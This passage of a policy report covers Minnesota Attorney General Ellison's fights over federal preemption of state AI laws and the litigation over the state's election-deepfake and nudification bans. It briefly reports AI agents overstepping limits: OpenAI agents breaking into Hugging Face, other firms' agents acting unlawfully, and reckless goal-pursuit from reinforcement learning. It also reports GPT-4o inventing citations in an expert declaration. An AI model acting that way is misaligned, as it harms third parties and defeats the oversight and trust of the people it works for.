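That makes large states especially powerful. A California law requires major developers, several of which are based there, to explain how they will reduce catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. A company that changes its training or testing to satisfy California will probably do so for all its customers, including those in states whose voters would have chosen different rules. Vice President JD Vance seemed to have this in mind in June 2025 when he said he could go "both ways" on the moratorium. He sympathized with Tennessee's protection of country musicians but opposed "California's progressive regulations".

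The last argument for the moratorium is competition with China. Obernolte said China was "bent on establishing dominance in this space", and Google called the moratorium a step toward protecting national security and American leadership in AI.

Some of these arguments persuaded Republicans. Eric Lucero, a Republican in the Minnesota Senate who co-signed several of Maye Quade's bills, compared AI to the interstate highways, whose width and surface do not change at a state line. But he said drivers who dislike the interstate can use back roads, while with AI "we are not given the choice to participate."

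### Which arguments the letters answer

The attorneys general's best reply is that Congress was offering nothing in exchange. The moratorium contained no federal rules on chatbots, deepfakes or rent-setting software, so removing the states' rules would have left none. This argument works well against the two bans of 2025, but it doesn't count against a federal law that replaces state protections with adequate ones.

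They also argued that states react faster than Congress. By November 2025, twenty states had comprehensive privacy laws, most of which let consumers opt out of high-risk automated decisions, while Congress had passed no comparable law. Congress did pass a bill in the spring of 2025 that increased penalties for distributing intimate images without consent, whether real or AI-generated.

On cost, the attorneys general described the state laws as "narrowly tailored" additions to older laws on unfair and deceptive practices, according to *State AGs Push Back (Again) Against Proposed State Law AI Ban* (Terrell, 2025). That description is fair for a ban on nude deepfakes, which costs an honest developer little, but it fits less well with Colorado's law against AI discrimination in housing, employment and education. Fifty narrow laws can still add up to a heavy burden for a small company. The published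 summaries of the letters include no response to concerns about that cumulative cost, California's influence or competition with China.

Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, was more willing to concede these points. In a separate letter in November 2025, *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*, he admitted that state action "risks creating a patchwork quilt of obligations" with unnecessary costs. He said his own state's law had "much room for improvement". He opposed the moratorium as firmly as his colleagues, but would accept federal preemption of state law in most areas if the federal rules were strong and state attorneys general could enforce them.

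Weiser's position seems easier to defend than a flat refusal because it addresses the complaint about fifty different sets of state rules without leaving consumers unprotected. But Congress might pass weak rules and call them strong. States would then have given up their own laws for very little and might wait years for Congress to correct the mistake.

### The KIDS Act

On May 27, 2026, Ellison and 43 other attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders to oppose the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act (KIDS Act), a House bill that would set federal rules for children's online safety and broadly preempt state laws on the subject. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison and bipartisan coalition oppose KIDS Act* (2026), the bill would displace state laws on harms to minors from social media, gaming platforms, obscenity and AI chatbots.

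Congress was offering some federal rules in this case, so the attorneys general objected to the kind of preemption. A federal law can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. For example, Congress might require chatbot companies to warn minors that they are talking to software, while Minnesota bars those companies from offering minors romantic role-play. A company would have to obey both rules if the federal law were a floor, but Minnesota could not enforce its own rule if the federal law were a ceiling that covered the whole subject.

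The coalition preferred the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, which would leave states free to enforce stronger protections. It would also impose a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Ellison's office had recommended specific design rules in its reports, such as bans on infinite scroll and autoplay. Unlike such rules, a duty of care could cover harmful features that nobody has invented yet, but it gives companies more room to argue about what the law requires.

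In the press release, Ellison said that "the deck is stacked against young people online" and that the KIDS Act "misses the mark in several extremely significant ways." He promised to keep standing up to companies that try "to turn a profit by harming our children." He mostly criticized what the companies do to young people, while the coalition made the detailed argument about preemption.

### The September 2026 letter

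On September 24, 2026, Ellison joined 25 other attorneys general in asking Congress to regulate AI development immediately. Their concerns were much broader than in the earlier letters and included threats to the financial system, critical infrastructure and national security. They cited the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and said Anthropic and Meta had since acknowledged dangerous and unlawful actions by their own agents. They said reinforcement learning, a training method in which developers reward a model for achieving goals, leads models to take reckless measures to finish their tasks.

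According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026), the attorneys general said any federal scheme must include:

- federal oversight of safety testing, led by experts and using consistent benchmarks;
- government-led responses to incidents, with public findings;
- safety decisions by experienced people who are free of pressure to maximize profit;
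- international cooperation to pace AI's progress and prevent "harmful superintelligence";
- no preemption of state laws, and full authority for state officials to enforce the federal ones.

The demand on incidents is the easiest to picture because federal investigators already study plane crashes and publish their findings to help other airlines and manufacturers avoid the same failure. The demand on pace is much harder to turn into law. The coalition wanted development to proceed at "an intentional pace", but the Illinois summary gives no threshold at which a company would have to slow down. American law also couldn't bind a developer in China, which is presumably why the attorneys general asked for international cooperation.

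The Minnesota Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026), opens with both parts of the last demand. The second part, state enforcement, should be fairly easy for Congress to accept. If Minnesota and Texas enforce the same federal statute, a company still has one set of rules to follow, and more officials can catch violations. Weiser asked for the same power in 2025.

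The condition against preemption is the main obstacle, and Ellison's comparison to other regulated products does not support it. He said that the government regulates everything from aircraft to aspirin and that "it is past time Congress do the same with artificial intelligence." But the federal government, not the states, certifies aircraft and approves new drugs, although people can still bring many injury claims under state law. The case for state rules is strongest for harms like nude deepfakes of classmates, where a local prosecutor can act and the developer's training methods hardly matter. It is weaker for an AI agent that might attack a power grid, because Minnesota cannot test every advanced model and its residents would be exposed to those it never tested.

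A law could give the federal government control over how companies build and test the most powerful models and leave states to regulate harmful uses. The coalition instead opposed preemption of any kind. One argument for this position is that a state law can still protect people if the federal regulator is slow or friendly to the industry.

Fewer attorneys general went this far. Ohio and Tennessee had led the letter against the KIDS Act, and Utah and New Hampshire had helped lead the one in November 2025, but none of the four signed in September. A state official can want to protect state laws without wanting Congress to slow AI development. Colorado signed, even though Weiser had told Congress ten months earlier that preemption could be acceptable.

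### Preemption bills at the end of 2026

Congress has moved from bare moratoriums toward bills that combine preemption with federal rules. In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The draft is narrower than the 2025 moratorium and covers the area where one state's rules affect everyone. Much would depend on how a court defined "development". A law against releasing an image generator that can undress people might count as regulating either use or development.

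A safety group said the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that within a week a leading House Democrat had undercut the draft.

By September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger bill. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Its substance was close to what Ellison's coalition requested ten days later, but it did not meet his first condition. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by then, as Bullis (2026) noted in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.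 Late that month, the only AI measure Congress seemed likely to pass before the midterm elections concerned electricity costs, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026).

The patchwork of state laws was still in place in early December. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think a federal standard could follow, but they do not expect the election to end the patchwork. A Democratic majority may not give Ellison what he wants, because Trahan, a Democrat, co-wrote the June draft, and any bill would ordinarily need the signature of Trump, who has asked for a single national standard since 2025.

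## Defending Minnesota's deepfake and nudification laws in court

Opponents of Minnesota's AI laws have asked federal judges to block two of them, a ban on election deepfakes and a newer ban on nudification. Ellison is a defendant in each case because he can enforce the laws. In their briefs, his lawyers make arguments that might win the case, and these don't always reflect his own views, though he has emphatically supported the nudification ban.

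### The election deepfake law and the Harris video

Minnesota passed its election law in 2023. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) sets out the original text, which made it a crime to disseminate a deepfake, or to agree to, if:

- the person knew or reasonably should have known that it was a deepfake;
- the dissemination took place within 90 days before an election;
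- the individual depicted had not consented;
- the person intended to injure a candidate or influence the result.

A deepfake must be realistic enough to fool a reasonable person and depend substantially on technical means, so a human impression doesn't count. The basic penalty is up to 90 days in prison and a $1,000 fine, rising to five years and $10,000 in aggravated cases. Ellison, local prosecutors, the person depicted and a candidate harmed by the deepfake can also ask a judge to order whoever is spreading it to stop.

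In 2024, legislators extended the law to the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and to the absentee voting period. A state or local candidate convicted under it now forfeits the nomination or office. Legislators also replaced "reasonably should know" with "reckless disregard", which makes prosecution harder because someone who shares a convincing fake out of mere carelessness is probably no longer guilty.

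The test case was a video that Christopher Kohls, a conservative commentator, posted on July 26, 2024. In it, an AI-generated imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls titled the video a parody and disclosed that he had digitally altered it. Elon Musk shared it on X without a label, and Mary Franson, a member of the Minnesota House, reposted Musk's version the next day, also without one.

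Kohls's label takes his post outside the law, because a reasonable viewer who reads it won't think Harris said those things. Franson's repost may be covered. She followed Kohls's accounts and admitted that she regularly shared AI-generated political content, so a prosecutor could argue that she knew software had produced the voice. She reposted the video 101 days before the November election but only 23 days before the Democratic convention, so it seems to fall within the window that legislators had just added. Intent would be the hardest element to prove, since Franson described such posts as comedy or satire.

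### Who could sue, and when

Kohls and Franson sued Ellison and a county attorney in September 2024, claiming that the law violated the First Amendment. Nobody had threatened to prosecute them, so they had to establish standing, which requires a real injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Someone who challenges a law before the state enforces it can meet that requirement by showing that she intends to say something the law arguably forbids and faces a credible threat of prosecution.

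Judge Laura Provinzino ruled in January 2025 that only Franson had standing, and in February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, agreed. Chief Judge Colloton (2026), in *Kohls v. Ellison*, reasoned, as the district court had, that labeled parodies are not deepfakes under the statute, so Kohls had nothing to fear from it for his labeled videos. Kohls said he also posted unlabeled videos but gave no evidence of any. He also argued that the law would deter others from sharing his work and cost him income, but users had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times, and he could not show that anyone had held back.

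Ellison's office tried to have Franson's claim thrown out as well, arguing that no reasonable person would believe the Harris video even without a label. The argument was awkward for a state defending a law against convincing fakes. One of the state's own experts had testified that users often cannot tell whether a deepfake is real, and both courts quoted that testimony against it. There was also evidence that a sitting governor and a US senator had found the video realistic.

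Franson still did not get a preliminary injunction. A judge deciding whether to grant one considers whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether she will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, how that harm compares with the harm of blocking the law, and the public interest. Franson had waited more than sixteen months after the law passed, and the courts reasoned that this delay showed she did not urgently need a judge to suspend the law.

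Franson replied that the 2024 amendments had restarted the clock. Colloton answered that they left the basic prohibition unchanged, and that Franson, who voted for the law in 2023, had known everything she needed to sue since then. He said the amendments changed only timing and penalties, overlooking a change to the required mental state, but that change narrowed the law and would not have helped her. Franson also said there had been no federal elections in 2023. There had been state and local elections, however, and she had not limited her claim about sharing such videos to federal races.

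Franson's best argument was that the Supreme Court treats even a brief loss of free speech as irreparable. The Eighth Circuit held that a plaintiff must still act with reasonable diligence. That rule is sensible for emergency relief, but it leaves a speaker exposed to prosecution while a slow case proceeds, even if her claim is strong. Neither court decided whether the law is constitutional. Franson can still seek a permanent injunction, for which different considerations apply, and Kohls can offer new evidence of standing. The February decision still stood that August, when Ellison's office relied on it against xAI.

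### The Hancock declaration

The state had also prepared to defend the law on its merits. Jeff Hancock, a Stanford communication professor who studies deception and technology, wrote a declaration for Ellison's office on the dangers of deepfakes. In November 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers could not find a study he had cited, and they told the court that it did not exist and that an AI model had probably invented it.

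Hancock admitted that two of the works he cited did not exist and that a third citation named the wrong authors. He had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, while researching and drafting. He said he had left himself notes to add citations, and he believed the model had treated those notes as instructions and made up references. He stood by the substance of his testimony. Ellison's office said it had not known about the false citations and asked to file a corrected declaration.

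Provinzino accepted that the office had not known, but in January 2025 she refused to accept a corrected version and excluded Hancock's testimony. She reasoned that an expert who swears to a document under penalty of perjury without checking its sources loses his credibility, and that correcting the document does not restore it. She also reminded the state's lawyers of their own duty to verify what they file, and suggested that lawyers ask witnesses whether they have used AI.

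The exclusion did not affect the result. Provinzino decided the motion on irreparable harm, and her injunction ruling noted that this made the state's expert opinions "largely irrelevant" because Hancock's evidence concerned the First Amendment. His mistake doesn't show that his claims about deepfakes were wrong. But the state was arguing in court that people need protection from convincing AI fabrications, and neither its expert nor its lawyers had noticed the AI fabrications in their own filing.

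### X Corp.'s challenge and Section 230

Musk's X Corp., which runs the social network X, sued over the same law in April 2025. It argued that the law violates the First Amendment because its vague criminal rules would push platforms to remove lawful political speech. It also argued that Section 230 bars the state from applying the law to platforms.

If, on the weekend before an election, an X user uploaded a fake recording of a candidate admitting to bribery, Minnesota could prosecute the user. But to punish X for carrying the recording, the state would have to treat the company as the publisher of someone else's content, which Section 230 generally forbids. Section 230 makes an exception for federal crimes, but no general one for state crimes. A federal court in California struck down a related state law on election deepfakes in August 2025.

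The elements of Minnesota's law complicate X's position more than that example suggests. A company that hosts millions of posts automatically rarely intends to injure a particular candidate, and a company the state could not convict has trouble showing the legal injury it needs to sue. X amended its complaint after a ruling on standing in December 2025, and Ellison moved to dismiss the amended version in September 2026.

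### The nudification ban

The nudification law, HF 1606, targets nudification tools rather than the people who share the images. It passed the House 132 to 1 and the Senate 65 to 0, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Rep. Jess Hanson blasts Elon Musk's challenge of Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). It took effect on August 1, 2026. No one who controls a website, app or program may let people use it to nudify images. The penalty is up to $500,000 per violation, and victims can sue. The law plainly covers general image generators such as xAI's Grok Imagine, which the draft in Ellison's 2025 report might not have covered.

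The rule applies to an image only if a reasonable person would believe the added intimate part belongs to the person shown. The legislature exempted tools that require substantial technical or artistic skill, so a person can still make such an image by hand in Photoshop.

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes the testimony behind the law. Three women told a House committee that a man they had all known and trusted had made sexual images of them. One of them, Jessica Guistolise, said he had used a family photo from her private Facebook account and targeted more than 80 other women. Another, Megan Hurley, missed two months of work and went into debt while helping to identify and notify the others.

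The office paired these accounts with evidence about children. One study estimated that users of an image-editing tool made about 3 million photorealistic sexualized images in its first 11 days, including 23,000 of children. The office's press releases identify the tool as Grok. The number of images of children is alarming even if the estimate is several times too high. "Sexualized" may be a broader category than the statute's, so we can't tell from the total how many images the law would have prevented.

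xAI's own figures also helped the state. In its complaint the company said that in 2026 alone it had suspended 50,000 accounts and made more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. xAI offered these numbers as proof that it enforces its rules. Ellison's lawyers replied that so much abuse, while other laws were already in force, shows that those laws are not enough.

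### xAI's case that the ban is too broad

xAI does not dispute that Minnesota may fight non-consensual nude images. It says the legislature did so clumsily. A court can strike down a law as overbroad if it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech compared with the speech it may legitimately forbid. xAI therefore emphasized harmless images: shirtless men, people in swimwear, and a picture of the politicians J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers, according to Gizmodo. These examples are less far-fetched than they sound. The ban borrows its definition of "intimate part" from Minnesota's sexual-assault law, which includes the inner thigh, buttocks and breast.

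Ellison's office answered that the realism requirement excludes parody, and cited *Kohls*. The comparison is imperfect because the election law's test is whether viewers would believe the event happened, while the nudification law's test is whether they would believe the body part belongs to the person. Nobody would think the two politicians really met in a sumo ring, but a viewer might still believe that a realistic bare chest was the governor's.

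Consent is a bigger problem for the state. xAI objected that the ban covers images people make of themselves, or of others who agree. The office did not point to an exception for these images. It argued that an adult who wants a nude photo can take one, and that the state may ban one harmful method without banning others. Taking a photo is an option for most people, but a woman who has had a mastectomy cannot photograph how she might look after reconstruction. The office's better answer is that xAI has to show that such cases are substantial relative to the unlawful ones, and xAI offered no figures for them.

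xAI also objected to the penalties. According to its complaint, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, a platform can be liable without knowing about an image or intending anyone to make it. xAI calculated that a business whose users made 100,000 covered images could owe $50 billion if fined the maximum for each, according to TechSpot. Still, the law has no defense for a company that tried hard to block such images, which gives companies a reason to block many lawful ones too. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression also thought some of the law's language went too far, according to Klasfeld (2026) in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*.

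### Whose speech is it?

The state's reply on standing was cleverer than its reply on consent. A company may sometimes assert its users' free-speech rights, but only if its interests match theirs. Ellison's lawyers argued that xAI cannot speak for people who want to nudify images, because it forbids nudification and has sued users over it. The argument is persuasive about those users but much less so about someone who wants to make a sumo cartoon, which xAI would presumably be glad to allow.

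The office also argued that xAI has no speech of its own at stake. xAI had described Grok's output as "images and videos that users create", and the office accepted that description, arguing that the users may be speaking but xAI only supplies a tool. xAI would find it harder to blame users for the illegal pictures if it claimed the output as its own expression, but if the expression belongs to the users, it has to show that it can represent them.

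The office extended the same idea to the law as a whole, arguing that the ban regulates a product's function and not its content. Ellison's reports had recommended this distinction, and a Minnesota judge had accepted it in the TikTok case. The distinction affects what the state must prove. If the ban is neutral about content, the state needs to show only that it serves a substantial interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. If it targets content, the state must usually prove that no less restrictive measure would work as well.

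The distinction is harder to defend here than for infinite scroll. A judge can tell whether an app has infinite scroll without looking at any posts, but has to look at the image to tell whether Grok has broken this law. Even the office's September press release described the statute as "banning the publication of AI-nudified images", which is closer to xAI's description of the law than to the brief's.

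The ban could survive even if the state lost that argument. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court applied the stricter test to a law against sharing private sexual images without consent, and upheld it. But that law depended on the absence of consent. xAI says Minnesota could rely on such measures, including the federal Take It Down Act, which deals with images after someone publishes them. Ellison's lawyers compared this to putting out buckets instead of stopping a leak. They noted that more than half of victims do not know who made the images, and argued that the injury begins when the software produces the picture, before anyone shares it.

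### The Justice Department and the rulings

The US Justice Department filed a statement on August 18, eight months after Trump's executive order against state AI laws. It took no position on the injunction, according to Constantin, though headlines described the statement as backing xAI. The department argued that Minnesota goes further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only the First Amendment as a basis for the suit, and neither point establishes a violation of it.

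The early rulings depended on timing. The governor signed the ban on May 7, but xAI did not sue until July 27. Two days later it asked for a temporary restraining order, a short emergency order that can be granted before a full hearing. Judge Frank (2026), in *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, refused on July 31, citing the trial court's ruling in *Kohls* on delay. The state had noted that opponents of another Minnesota law, a ban on prediction markets due to start on the same day, sued in May and June, early enough for a judge to rule in time.

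Donovan Frank denied a preliminary injunction on September 4 for much the same reason. If xAI had really feared irreparable harm, he wrote, it "would have acted more quickly". He also found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State", but left the First Amendment questions for later. Ellison responded that he was "extremely proud to be defending this law" and that such "repulsive behavior is not welcome in Minnesota" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). xAI appealed the same day. Frank then declined to suspend the law during the appeal (Miller, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*, 2026).

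On October 2 the Eighth Circuit blocked enforcement while the appeal proceeds, which Frank had refused to do. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The judges may have thought xAI likely to win on free speech, or only that its delay was excusable. *Kohls* did not compel them to rule for the state, because Franson had waited sixteen months, much of that time with the law in force, while xAI sued in under three months and before the ban took effect.

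xAI asked Frank only to bar enforcement against itself. If the Eighth Circuit's order goes no further than that, Ellison could still use the law against the small apps that advertise undressing people as their main purpose, although news reports describe the whole law as on hold.
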